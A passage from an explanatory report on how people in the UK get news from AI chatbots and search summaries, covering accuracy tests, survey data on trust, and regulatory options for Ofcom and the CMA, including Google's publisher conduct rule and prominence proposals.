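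The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, meaning that their answers challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR also compared how often chatbots and search engines failed completely. A chatbot failed if its answer did none of these three things, and a search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often, even though the test was lenient on search engines. A results page with one sound article among several false ones passed, even if a user might well have clicked on a false one.

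AI search summaries failed more often than ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of those for which one appeared. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions. A year earlier, the EBU had left Google's AI Overviews out of its study because they often did not appear for news questions. If that reflects a change at Google and not just different questions, more people in the UK are now seeing summaries of contested news. Google disputed the method, calling the questions rare and pointing out that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection is reasonable, because the questions were about propaganda and few people ask them in a normal week.

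From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact routinely asked several AI models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months (Full Fact, 2026). Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, accepted as real an AI-generated picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances burning in Golders Green. One Gemini model wrongly said that Katie Hopkins had reportedly confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

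The 39 can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. Many entries on its list also cover several models at once. About four in five concern pictures or videos, which are a small part of what people ask about the news. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel meant for software developers and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google also objected to the channel and said the Gemini models were out of date. It said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

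Google's retest is weak evidence about breaking news, however, because it took place after Full Fact had published its articles. Several models corrected their answers once they could find a fact check, including all those that had treated a fake picture from a Ryanair flight as real. In the first few hours of a story, there is no fact check to find. Some errors also remained after the fact checks were published. For example, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said that he wasn't the mayor.

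AI tools also seem to have difficulty with questions about elections. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found a 90% failure rate on elections, but that figure includes answers that failed on bias or choice of sources, which are more open to disagreement.

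| Test | Answers collected | Tools or models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May to June 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity | 20% of answers significantly inaccurate |
| Full Fact | From February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 | 39 major errors, no rate |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | Google's AI Overviews | 11% of claims unsupported by the cited pages |
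| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Factual error in nearly 36% of election answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | About three-quarters of answers debunked a false story |

The results in this table can't show a trend, because no two tests asked the same questions or counted errors in the same way. A tool could have improved greatly since 2025 and still do worse on questions about hostile propaganda than it once did on questions about the World Cup. The safest conclusion is that errors are uncommon on settled facts but remain frequent on developing or disputed stories, where between a fifth and a half of answers may have a serious problem.

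### One wrong claim or one wrong answer?

The 11% for AI Overviews looks much better than the other rates, but it is a share of individual claims. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 per summary, and to check each against the pages cited. A claim rate of 11% means an average of 1.4 unsupported claims in every summary. If they fell at random, the share of summaries with at least one would be

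1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78,

or 78%. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

Of the 11% of claims that were unsupported, most were claims that the cited pages didn't mention (7.0% of all claims), and many of these may have been true. The pages conflicted with each other on another 1.4% and contradicted only 2.7%. If the contradicted claims were also spread randomly, about 30% of summaries would contain one, which is much closer to the rates in the tests that scored whole answers. Citing more credible sites wouldn't necessarily make summaries more accurate, since Xu and colleagues found little connection between the two.

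Results also depend on how a study checks citations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews on health questions and found support for only 47.1% of cited statements, compared with 89% in the study by Xu and colleagues. Health may be a harder subject than trending searches, but the health study also used a stricter test. It checked each statement against the source cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the summary. A correct statement with the wrong link would fail the first test but could pass the second.

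### What do users learn?

An answer that contains a mistake can still leave a reader better informed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, tested this by measuring people's beliefs instead of checking answers (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). In a series of randomised trials, 2,858 people in the UK rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about four political issues, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then researched two of the issues, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

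Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held for all four issues, and even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive.

Participants were randomly assigned a tool, so the result can't be due to better-informed people preferring chatbots. The experiment also compares using a chatbot with what people would otherwise have done, which the EBU study does not. People using search engines also find outdated pages, misread articles and give up early. If a chatbot gets 12 points right and one wrong, its user may well end up as well informed as someone who skimmed two articles.

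But the trial doesn't show that the accuracy tests are mistaken. Luettgau and colleagues asked about long-debated political issues, on which there is plenty of reliable material. They also set participants a research task, which probably made them more attentive than someone asking Copilot a quick question. And a few participants may have come away firmly believing something false without much affecting the average.

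Talking to a chatbot could shift people's political views as well as their knowledge, according to a separate study of nearly 77,000 UK participants. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the work, by researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute, the AI Security Institute and other institutions. The two results are compatible, since people can change their minds about an issue because they have learned about it. For news, a more demanding trial would use a story that broke the same morning, when reliable reports are scarce and the search results are still full of guesses.

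## Do people trust the news they get from AI tools?

In Ofcom's survey, 56% of UK adults said they trusted news written by AI less than news written by people, Xinhua reported. Ofcom's separate research on media habits, published in April 2026, put the figure at 57%, according to Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers. Digital Content Next calls these people "users", so the 57% may be a share of AI users rather than all adults. If so, using AI doesn't seem to make people much less wary of news written by AI.

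Both figures are comparisons with human journalism, which many people in the UK have a low opinion of, so they depend on that opinion too. The Reuters Institute found that 30% of people in the UK trust news overall, down five percentage points in a year and below the worldwide average of 37%. The broadcasting trade site IBC reported that in Ofcom's research on media habits, 19% of adults said they always trust mainstream media to be accurate and 21% said they always question it.

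The 56% who trust human journalists more than AI can include people who trust both, such as someone who would rate journalists nine out of ten for trust and AI seven. Not all of the other 44% trust AI to write the news, since they include people who distrust both equally and presumably some who have no opinion.

### Writing the news and passing it on

The 56% figure concerns who writes the news, so it applies better to a newspaper publishing a computer-written match report than to ChatGPT explaining a rail strike using journalists' articles. A reader could reasonably reject the match report and accept the explanation, because reporters had at least established the facts about the strike. She could also reasonably do the opposite if an editor had checked the match report and nobody had checked ChatGPT's answer.

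Publishers' own use of AI makes the distinction harder to draw. The BBC has piloted short AI-assisted summaries overseen by its editors, and its Polish service combines original journalism with articles translated with the help of AI, according to the Reuters Institute. People would disagree about whether to call these AI-written news or BBC journalism.

The surveys asked about different things:

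| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's news survey | News written by AI, compared with news written by people | 56% of UK adults trust it less |
| Ofcom's research on media habits | AI-generated news, compared with human-written content | 57% trust it less |
| Ofcom's news survey | News delivered through AI services | Second-lowest rating among news platforms |
| Digital News Report 2026 | News from AI chatbots | 20% of people worldwide trust it |

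Only the last two rows cover AI tools as a way to get news, so they are more relevant to the 21% of UK adults who use them that way. An answer from Gemini is Google's wording of somebody else's reporting, so a low rating could reflect doubts about the wording or the reporting.

### How AI services rank

Ofcom asked people how trustworthy, accurate and impartial they found different news sources. AI services did poorly on all three measures, with only social media and video-sharing platforms rated lower. Television, radio and print generally did better than online platforms, and news aggregators had the highest ratings among online sources.

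Ofcom's overview ranks news sources by trust but doesn't give the scores, so it's unclear how far AI services were above social media. Before Ofcom redesigned the survey, 68% rated television as trustworthy for news, 67% radio and 44% social media, The Media Leader reported. The ratings for television and for social media were each similar in 2018 and 2025, while newspapers rose from about six in ten to seven in ten, according to Ofcom. If social media is still in the mid-40s, AI services are above that, but the redesign may have changed the trust ratings, as it did the figures for use.

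Who does the rating also matters. A low score from people who get news from AI would be more serious than the same score from the general public, most of whom would be judging by reputation. The worldwide figures show how much the two groups' ratings can differ.

### Users and non-users

The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The overall figure of 20% is close to the non-users' figure because there are so many more of them. If u is the share of people who are users, then

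44u + 17(1 − u) = 20,

which gives u = 3/27, or about 11%. Allowing for rounding, it could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. That matches the 10% who use chatbots for news each week and is far below the share who use AI for any purpose. "Users" here therefore almost certainly means people who get news from chatbots, and someone who uses ChatGPT only for recipes counts as a non-user.

The same figures can be set out for 1,000 people:

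| | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 48 | 62 | 110 |
| Do not use them for news | 151 | 739 | 890 |
| Total | 199 | 801 | 1,000 |

About three-quarters of the people who trust news from chatbots don't get news from them. Many of these people may be happy with the news they already get.

People don't need to trust chatbots to use them. More than half of the users (62 of 110) didn't say they trusted the news they got from them, though some may have been undecided. Reeves described unreliable AI answers as "good enough" for most users in the UK. That attitude is reasonable when little depends on the answer. Someone who wants the gist of a dispute about parking charges can accept a source they wouldn't rely on when deciding how to vote.

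The 21% of UK adults who Ofcom found use AI for news therefore don't necessarily trust it. If the worldwide rate of trust applied to them, about 9% of UK adults would both use AI tools for news and trust what they get. The true share could well be lower, because Ofcom counts more casual users and people in the UK generally trust news less.

### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

The most obvious explanation for the gap between users and non-users is that people try chatbots for news because they already trust them. The Reuters Institute leans towards this view, describing trust as a factor in how many people start using chatbots for news. In the table above, 24% of those who trust chatbots use them for news, compared with 8% of everyone else.

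Using AI for news could also lead people to trust it more, even if its answers are unreliable. Someone who has asked Copilot about the news 50 times without noticing a mistake has a reason to trust it that a non-user lacks, though they may have overlooked some mistakes. Users can see at once whether an answer is quick and clear, but they have to check the source to tell an invented quotation from a real one. About a fifth of answers in the study by the EBU and the BBC had significant inaccuracies, and people who rarely open the sources would have missed most of them.

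People who catch a serious mistake may also stop using chatbots for news, and a later survey would count them as non-users. The remaining users would then be unusually trusting, even if trying a chatbot had lowered people's trust on average.

A third possibility is that something else, such as an interest in technology, makes people more likely both to use chatbots and to trust them. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in five is a technology enthusiast. Of the enthusiasts, 35% use chatbots for news and 60% trust them. Of everyone else, 4% use them and 10% trust them. Within each group, users are no more trusting than non-users, so neither trust nor use affects the other. Users are still more trusting overall, because a larger share of them are enthusiasts.

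For every 1,000 people, this gives:

- 102 users, of whom 45 trust chatbots, or 44%
- 898 non-users, of whom 155 trust chatbots, or 17%

These percentages match the institute's. The example works only if enthusiasts differ very sharply from everyone else, so an interest in technology probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It could easily explain part of it, and so could age, if younger people are both keener users and more trusting.

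A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures trust and use at the same time and doesn't show which came first.

Comparing one year's survey with the next wouldn't do much to show whether using chatbots builds trust or trust leads to use, either. If the whole 27-point gap existed because use builds trust, the rise in worldwide use from 7% to 10% would have raised overall trust by only 0.8 points (3% of people × 27 points), too little for the survey to detect. If the gap existed only because trust leads to use, a ten-point rise in trust would increase use by just 1.6 points.

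Interviewing the same people several times would show whether trust or use tended to change first. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of non-users to get news from a chatbot for a month, then compare the two halves' trust in it. The AI Security Institute's trial randomly assigned people to chatbots or search engines, but mainly to study what they learned about politics. Testing whether trust affects use is harder, because researchers can't assign people to trust something. They could instead show a random half of a group some evidence about chatbots' accuracy, check that it changed their trust, and then see whether it also changed what they used for news.

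All three explanations are probably partly right. Trust seems likely to matter most when people decide whether to try a chatbot for news, and their experience with it probably matters most when they decide whether to keep using it.

### Why the link is weaker for social media

Countries where more people trust chatbots for news also tend to have more people who use them for news. The Reuters Institute compared trust and use across markets and found a much stronger linear relationship for chatbots than for social media, as measured by R². Among individuals, the relationship between trust and use was also stronger for chatbots than for social media.

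The institute's explanation is that people usually get news from a chatbot deliberately, whereas they often come across it by chance on social media. Someone may see a story about the Budget on Facebook even if they don't trust Facebook as a source, but they are less likely to ask ChatGPT about it if they expect a wrong answer.

According to the Reuters Institute, 73% of people in the UK distrust news on social media, while Ofcom found that 60% of UK adults get news from social media and video-sharing platforms. If figures from two different surveys can be combined, at least a third of adults must do both, because the shares add up to 133%.

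Children also don't choose their main source of news by how much they trust it, and many probably don't choose it at all. In 2025, 52% of 12 to 15-year-olds told Ofcom that social media provided trustworthy news stories, compared with 82% for television. Yet in the 2026 survey, twice as many children in this age group got news from social media and video-sharing platforms as from television.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the one between individuals. In some countries the institute's online respondents are mostly younger English speakers, who may be more likely both to use chatbots and to trust them. This alone would create some correlation between use and trust across countries. The 27-point gap in trust between users and non-users is also too small to produce large national differences. The difference between South Korea's 14% use and the UK's 4% would put South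 Korea only 2.7 points ahead on trust (10% of people × 27 points). If two such countries differ by much more than that, trust among non-users must differ too, which suggests wider attitudes to technology are involved.

AI search summaries are more like social media than chatbots, because they appear whether or not anyone asked for them. Digital Content Next, citing Ofcom's research on media habits, reports that three-quarters of people come across these summaries, but that doesn't show that those people trust them. As more AI answers appear inside search engines and other familiar services, the link between trusting AI and getting news from it will probably weaken.

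### Publishers' names and the blame for mistakes

Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, used survey evidence to argue that the credibility of an AI answer depends on the publishers it cites. This conclusion suits publishers, who want AI companies to pay for their work, but other evidence makes it plausible. Ofcom notes that news aggregators, the highest-rated online route to news, mainly direct people to traditional news providers, whose familiar names appear beside the headlines.

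Services that carry trusted publishers' work can still get low trust ratings. BBC News is the provider people most often report seeing on social media and video-sharing platforms, yet those platforms have the lowest ratings. A BBC report may appear there next to a stranger's theory about the same event. Trust seems to depend on how easily people can tell reliable reporting from everything around it. That would also explain why AI services rank below aggregators, since a chatbot can merge several sources into a single paragraph.

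If a publisher's name makes an AI answer more credible, the publisher may also be blamed when the answer is wrong. When Perplexity altered a union leader's words from a BBC interview, a reader who had heard the interview could have concluded that the BBC had misquoted her. A reader who followed the link and found the correct words would have blamed Perplexity. Most people would not have known what she had said or had much reason to check, so they would have believed the altered quotation.

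A newspaper can't correct a wrong answer that an AI tool gives someone, and it may never learn that the answer existed. Blocking AI companies' crawlers reduces this risk, but it can also make a news outlet less visible in AI answers. The BBC is among the most trusted news brands in the UK, according to the Reuters Institute, but ChatGPT didn't cite it in any of its answers in the IPPR's test. ChatGPT's users therefore rarely see one of the names most likely to reassure them, and the BBC gets little credit when an answer is right.

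## What can UK regulators do about news reached through AI?

Suppose a radio station and ChatGPT both give the wrong winner of a by-election. Ofcom can investigate the station and, in a serious case, punish it, but it has no power to punish OpenAI for a wrong answer.

The station needs a licence and must follow Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, which requires broadcasters to report news with due accuracy and impartiality. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. Ofcom's *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) lists no comparable duty for online services. Online, Ofcom's job is to protect people from harmful content by making sure companies have suitable safety systems. The UK government's *Watch this space* (2026), a green paper consulting on media policy, also contrasts broadcasting with the internet, where people can publish video without meeting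 broadcast standards.

The Code doesn't apply to newspapers either. They follow their own codes of practice, and in many cases an independent body oversees them. A reader misled by a newspaper can therefore often complain to someone other than the publisher, but a misled ChatGPT user can generally complain only to OpenAI.

Extending the Code to AI tools would be difficult. In the year to March 2026, Ofcom closed 65,968 complaints about programmes, completed 25 investigations and found 14 breaches. This system works because everyone hears the same broadcast and Ofcom can check a recording. The 21% of adults who get news from AI tools amount to roughly 12 million people. Even if each asked only one question a month, the tools would produce 12 million answers, most seen only by the person who asked. A regulator would do better to put standard questions to each tool, as the EBU and the BBC did,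 and set a limit on serious errors. It would still have to decide what impartiality means in a reply to one person, whose question may be slanted.

### How far the Online Safety Act reaches

Ofcom's main powers over AI tools come from the Online Safety Act. According to the law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), which summarises Ofcom's guidance, the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography. A minister confirmed, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that an AI service counts as a search service if it searches the live internet for its results.

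Most use of AI for news should therefore fall under the Act, because a chatbot usually has to search to answer a question about recent events. But the Act does little to make answers accurate. Its duties mainly concern illegal content and content harmful to children, and an answer that names the wrong Pope is neither. Ofcom also cannot resolve individual complaints about online safety, although it can resolve complaints about television and radio.

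On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act. According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the government wants Ofcom to be able to enforce the rules on illegal content against one-to-one chatbots, media generators and coding tools. This would close a gap but change little for news, since the Act already covers chatbots that search the web and the new rules would not require chatbots' answers to be true.

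The government's other plans for chatbots concern children. In the *June progress statement*, a letter to Ofcom from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the minister said the government would ban chatbots from offering sexually explicit content to under-18s. The minister also announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which could affect news use more because most 12 to 15-year-olds get news from social media and video-sharing platforms. If they lose some of those services but keep their chatbots, more of them may start asking chatbots about the news.

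Ofcom can also do research and make recommendations, but neither obliges a company to correct an answer. Its plans for 2026/27 include research on trust in chatbots and preparation for new AI duties, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Ofcom's discussion paper *The Era of Answer Engines* treats ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews as two forms of AI search and considers their effects on public service media.

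### Media plurality

Media plurality means that people can get news from a range of viewpoints and no one has too much control over the news. UK law protects it mainly by checking who buys news companies. In February 2026, for example, the Culture Secretary intervened in a proposed takeover of the Telegraph by DMGT, which owns the Daily Mail. The statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026) cites concerns from the Enterprise Act 2002 about whether each news market would keep a sufficient plurality of views and whether enough different people would control the media serving each audience. The intervention required Ofcom to report on these concerns and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to report on competition.

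An AI company can gain influence over the news without buying a newspaper. In the IPPR's test, ChatGPT cited the Guardian, whose journalism OpenAI has licensed, in 58% of its answers. Such a licence doesn't change who owns the newspaper, so it doesn't lead to a plurality inquiry.

Ofcom identified this kind of problem before chatbots became popular. In *The future of media plurality in the UK* (2021), it said that the move online had made it harder to understand who or what influences the news that intermediaries show people, and so harder to measure plurality. Ofcom's *Media plurality and online news* (2022) set out options for regulation. But when Ofcom reviewed the media ownership rules in November 2024, it repeated its earlier recommendations and added no new ones. The same month, in *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee criticised the government for leaving online intermediaries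 out of its plans to widen the merger rules.

AI tools have probably had a modest effect on plurality so far. ChatGPT reaches 13% of adults with news in a month, which limits the effect of the Guardian's strong position there. If each of those adults asked one question, 58% of them, or about 7.5% of all adults, would get an answer citing the Guardian, compared with the 77% of adults the BBC reaches.

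Measuring publishers' influence is a more immediate problem. Someone who reads the Telegraph's reporting only in ChatGPT's answers will probably tell Ofcom that their news source is ChatGPT, not the Telegraph. If many people do this, Ofcom will underestimate some publishers' influence when it assesses a merger. AI companies' records of which publishers they cite would be more reliable than users' memories.

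### The competition authority's rules for Google

The CMA has stronger powers than Ofcom here, though only over Google. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. It gave Google this status for general search on 10 October 2025. More than 90% of UK searches go through Google, according to V2 Radio's *Google search given nine months to implement UK conduct requirement*.

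After a consultation that began in January 2026, the CMA imposed its first rule on 3 June. CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains how it covers some AI products more fully than others:

| | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini app | Other companies' AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Google's designated search service | Yes | No | No |
| Publishers can withhold pages that Google collected for search | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
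| Google must credit publishers clearly and accurately | Yes | No | Not covered |
| Google must give publishers figures on how users engage with their content | Yes | No | Not covered |

Gemini is partly covered because Google's other AI products can use pages that Google collected for search. A publisher can now refuse to let Google train AI models on those pages or fine-tune them, which means training them further for a particular purpose. It can also refuse to let Google use the pages for grounding, which means basing an answer on pages retrieved when someone asks a question.

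Google must not lower a publisher's ranking in ordinary search results for refusing to let AI use its content. This is the most important protection, because without it a newspaper that depends on search traffic could not risk refusing. Publishers will also be able to withhold single pages or sections from AI features within search. A local paper could keep an investigation into a care home out of AI Overviews but allow its football results to appear there.

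The rule doesn't require Google to remove material that its models have already learned from, and Google may still use open-source datasets that contain articles a publisher has withheld. The CMA reasoned that anyone can use such datasets, and that other parts of the rule stop Google from getting round a refusal, for example by paying another company to collect the pages.

The rule was not yet fully in effect in December 2026. Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google expected to launch some controls in June 2026 but needed the full nine months for page-level ones.

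The CMA added two more requirements on 17 June, on fair ranking and data portability, according to *The tiger awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe. Fair ranking does not mean favouring news publishers or the BBC. Meanwhile, Google has voluntarily given publishers more space. It has begun putting boxes of news links inside AI Overviews, in up to a fifth of news searches, according to *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Tobitt, 2026).

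### What Google and the publishers argued

Google told the CMA that page-level controls would give users an inconsistent service and force Google to keep revisiting websites, which would burden both Google and the sites. The CMA found no evidence that the controls would require more visits and pointed out that Google already offers similar ones for other purposes.

Google also warned that publishers could free-ride if they were allowed to refuse training but accept grounding. They would keep the visitors that AI answers send them without contributing to the models that generate those answers. This objection is reasonable, but publishers could reply that Google benefits from grounding too, because it needs current reporting to answer questions about the day's news. The CMA decided against separate controls outside search, saying it had seen no evidence that they were necessary.

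A further objection was that Google could face heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals. Ofcom's findings give some support to this objection, since most people who use AI tools for news use ChatGPT, which the CMA's rule doesn't cover. But there is a good reason to treat Google differently, because a newspaper can block OpenAI's crawlers without disappearing from the search engine that most of its readers use.

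Some publishers doubt that a right to refuse will help them much while AI Overviews are so prominent. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two newspapers cover the same story, and each can stay in the AI summary or withdraw. The table gives the clicks the first newspaper receives from every 100 searches.

| | Rival stays | Rival withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| First newspaper stays | 10 | 18 |
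| First newspaper withdraws | 6 | 15 |

Each newspaper gets more clicks by staying, whatever the other does. So both stay and get 10 clicks each, even though each would get 15 if both withdrew and Google had nothing to summarise. In reality there are hundreds of news sites, so a joint withdrawal is even less likely. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, at least until other sites rewrite it.

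This is the best argument for going beyond a right to refuse. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? were among those that urged the CMA to move faster on fair terms, including payment. The CMA expects the new controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and has promised further measures "if needed". One respondent to its consultation proposed compulsory licensing, arguing that publishers' weak bargaining position in the EU had undermined their legal right to refuse or charge a fee.

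Publishers are also trying to get paid without the CMA's help. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a plan in which publishers would add terms to their news websites allowing copying only for search, bill AI companies that ignore those terms and sue any that don't pay. The government's separate work on AI and copyright was unfinished when the CMA made its decision in June.

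The IPPR, a think tank, wants AI companies to pay for the news they use and wants labels showing where AI answers come from. Caithness Business' *Should the BBC allow greater access to its news content* reports that the IPPR would also use public money to back an AI news service led by the BBC. That could give people an AI tool that draws on BBC reporting, but they would have to choose it over ChatGPT.

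### Prominence for public service news

Prominence rules make certain content easy to find. Because of them, the first five channels on a British television belong to public service broadcasters, such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, which must by law provide certain kinds of programmes. The Media Act 2024 extends the idea to these broadcasters' streaming apps, and Ofcom has recommended that the rules apply to 15 connected TV platforms.

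The closest rule to a prominence requirement for AI tools covers radio. Under the same Act, designated voice-activated services must reliably play a UK station when someone asks for it, according to Ofcom's *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025). Someone who asks a smart speaker for Radio 4 should get Radio 4, but the rule doesn't affect whose reporting they hear when they ask who won the by-election.

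Ofcom called for broader rules in July 2025. In *Public service content should be findable on YouTube* (2025), it warned that traditional public service television was endangered and recommended that public service content be prominent on third-party platforms. The full review, *The future of public service media*, mentions generative AI as a technology that is changing how people find content, but Ofcom aimed its recommendation at video platforms such as YouTube.

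In June 2026 the government responded with the green paper, which proposed exploring laws that would make social media companies, and potentially video-sharing platforms, give prominence to trustworthy news. The news given prominence could come from national and local newspapers as well as broadcasters. Ian Murray, the media minister, said the government would first ask platforms to make changes voluntarily, according to Press Gazette's *News publishers could be made prominent at top of YouTube*.

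AI tools are not among the services named in the proposal. The UK government says only that the rules should be able to evolve with "technology and AI advancements". Elsewhere in the green paper, it worries that AI summaries weaken news brands, draw visitors away from them and contain errors. It cites the BBC's 2024 finding that 51% of AI answers had significant problems, although the share was lower when the BBC repeated the test in 2025.

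The timing may partly explain why AI got so little attention. The consultation closed on 31 August, according to the UK government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*, two weeks before Ofcom announced the 21% figure. Ofcom had released the underlying data in May, but few respondents are likely to have checked it for the AI question.

It would also be hard to apply prominence to a chatbot. On a television, the BBC can be listed first, and viewers can ignore it. A chatbot often gives one answer, so a rule would have to influence which articles the tool reads, which publishers it names or which links it shows first. The lightest rule would add a link to public service coverage below the answer without changing the answer itself. A stronger rule would require the tool to use BBC reporting, but the BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers and would first have to agree to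 let them in, perhaps for a fee.

### The BBC Charter review

The current BBC Charter ends in December 2027, and the next one is another chance to settle some of these questions. The UK government began its review with *Britain's Story* (2025), and European broadcasters used the consultation to ask for "future-proofed prominence rules" (EBU, 2026).

Two parliamentary committees have since made recommendations. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) calls for minimum standards in deals between public service media and video-sharing platforms, with legislation if voluntary agreements prove inadequate. It mentions prominence, data access and fair value, which the BBC would also want from an AI company, though the recommendation concerns video. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter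 Review* (2026) proposes giving the BBC new public purposes on technology and on combating misinformation.

The government had not published its decisions by 8 December 2026, when Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, said that a white paper would appear before Christmas, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026). BBC funding was also undecided. Timson (2026), in *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?*, wrote that the Trump administration had opposed a plan to make streaming customers pay the licence fee, because it would harm US companies. Prominence rules for AI tools would also apply mostly to US companies and could meet the same resistance.

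### Who decides which news to promote?

Critics of prominence rules ask who would choose the favoured publishers. *Prominence for news online* (Enders Analysis, 2026) describes "quality news" as extremely difficult to define, and deciding which providers qualify as almost as hard. The government has suggested starting from the Online Safety Act's definition of a recognised news publisher, which includes broadcasters and UK-based organisations that have editorial control, a standards code and a way of handling complaints. This definition tests a publisher's procedures rather than the accuracy of its stories, so it could include a careless newspaper and exclude a careful reporter who works alone.

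The free-market Adam Smith Institute objects on principle. In *Taming the Hydra*, it argues that broadcasting is speech and that the state should regulate it like books and newspapers, and it blames Ofcom's existing powers for reducing competition and plurality. Someone who accepts this would worry even more about AI answers, because ministers have an interest in how the news portrays them, and a law that gives some outlets a better position in every chatbot could be hard for readers to notice or avoid. MPs' concern about political appointments to the BBC's board shows that free-market groups are not alone in worrying about government influence.

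Supporters of prominence rules can answer that AI companies already affect which publishers people see, through their licences, search indexes and ranking methods, and don't have to explain or justify the result. Azzurra Moores of Demos made a similar point about social media when the green paper came out, noting that no rules govern how platforms rank what appears in people's feeds. But readers can switch from one company's tool to another, while a law would apply to all of them. Requiring AI companies to publish which news sources they cite, and how often, would be a sensible step before prominence rules, because it would expose existing biases without the government having to choose which publishers to favour.

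### Which proposals does the 21% support?

| Proposal | What the 21% contributes | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Include AI tools in plurality assessments | Strong support, since they reach more adults than news aggregators | Which publishers people see in answers, and how much they rely on them |
| Extend prominence rules to AI tools | Some support, since rules for social media alone would miss this route | Whether AI users miss out on public service news, and whether prominence would change that |
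| Set accuracy standards for AI answers | An idea of how many people errors could affect | Error rates for AI tools, compared with those for journalists and search engines |
| Require credit and links | Little | How often AI tools credit the wrong source, and whether people use the links |
| Make AI companies pay publishers | Little | Visits lost to AI, and how much the journalism is worth to AI companies |
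| Control Google's use of publishers' content | Very little | Google's power in search, and the effect of AI Overviews on visits |

The case for prominence is weaker than it may seem from the 21% figure, because most people who get news from AI tools also get it from a broadcaster or publisher. A better argument would be that they rely on AI for particular stories and miss reliable reporting on those, but Ofcom's survey doesn't measure whether this happens.

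The CMA based its rule on Google's dominance of search, so the rule doesn't depend on Ofcom's 21% figure. The survey also probably leaves out most people who see news only in AI Overviews. Publishers would have had just as good a case for controlling how Google uses their articles if Ofcom had found that 5% of adults used AI tools for news.
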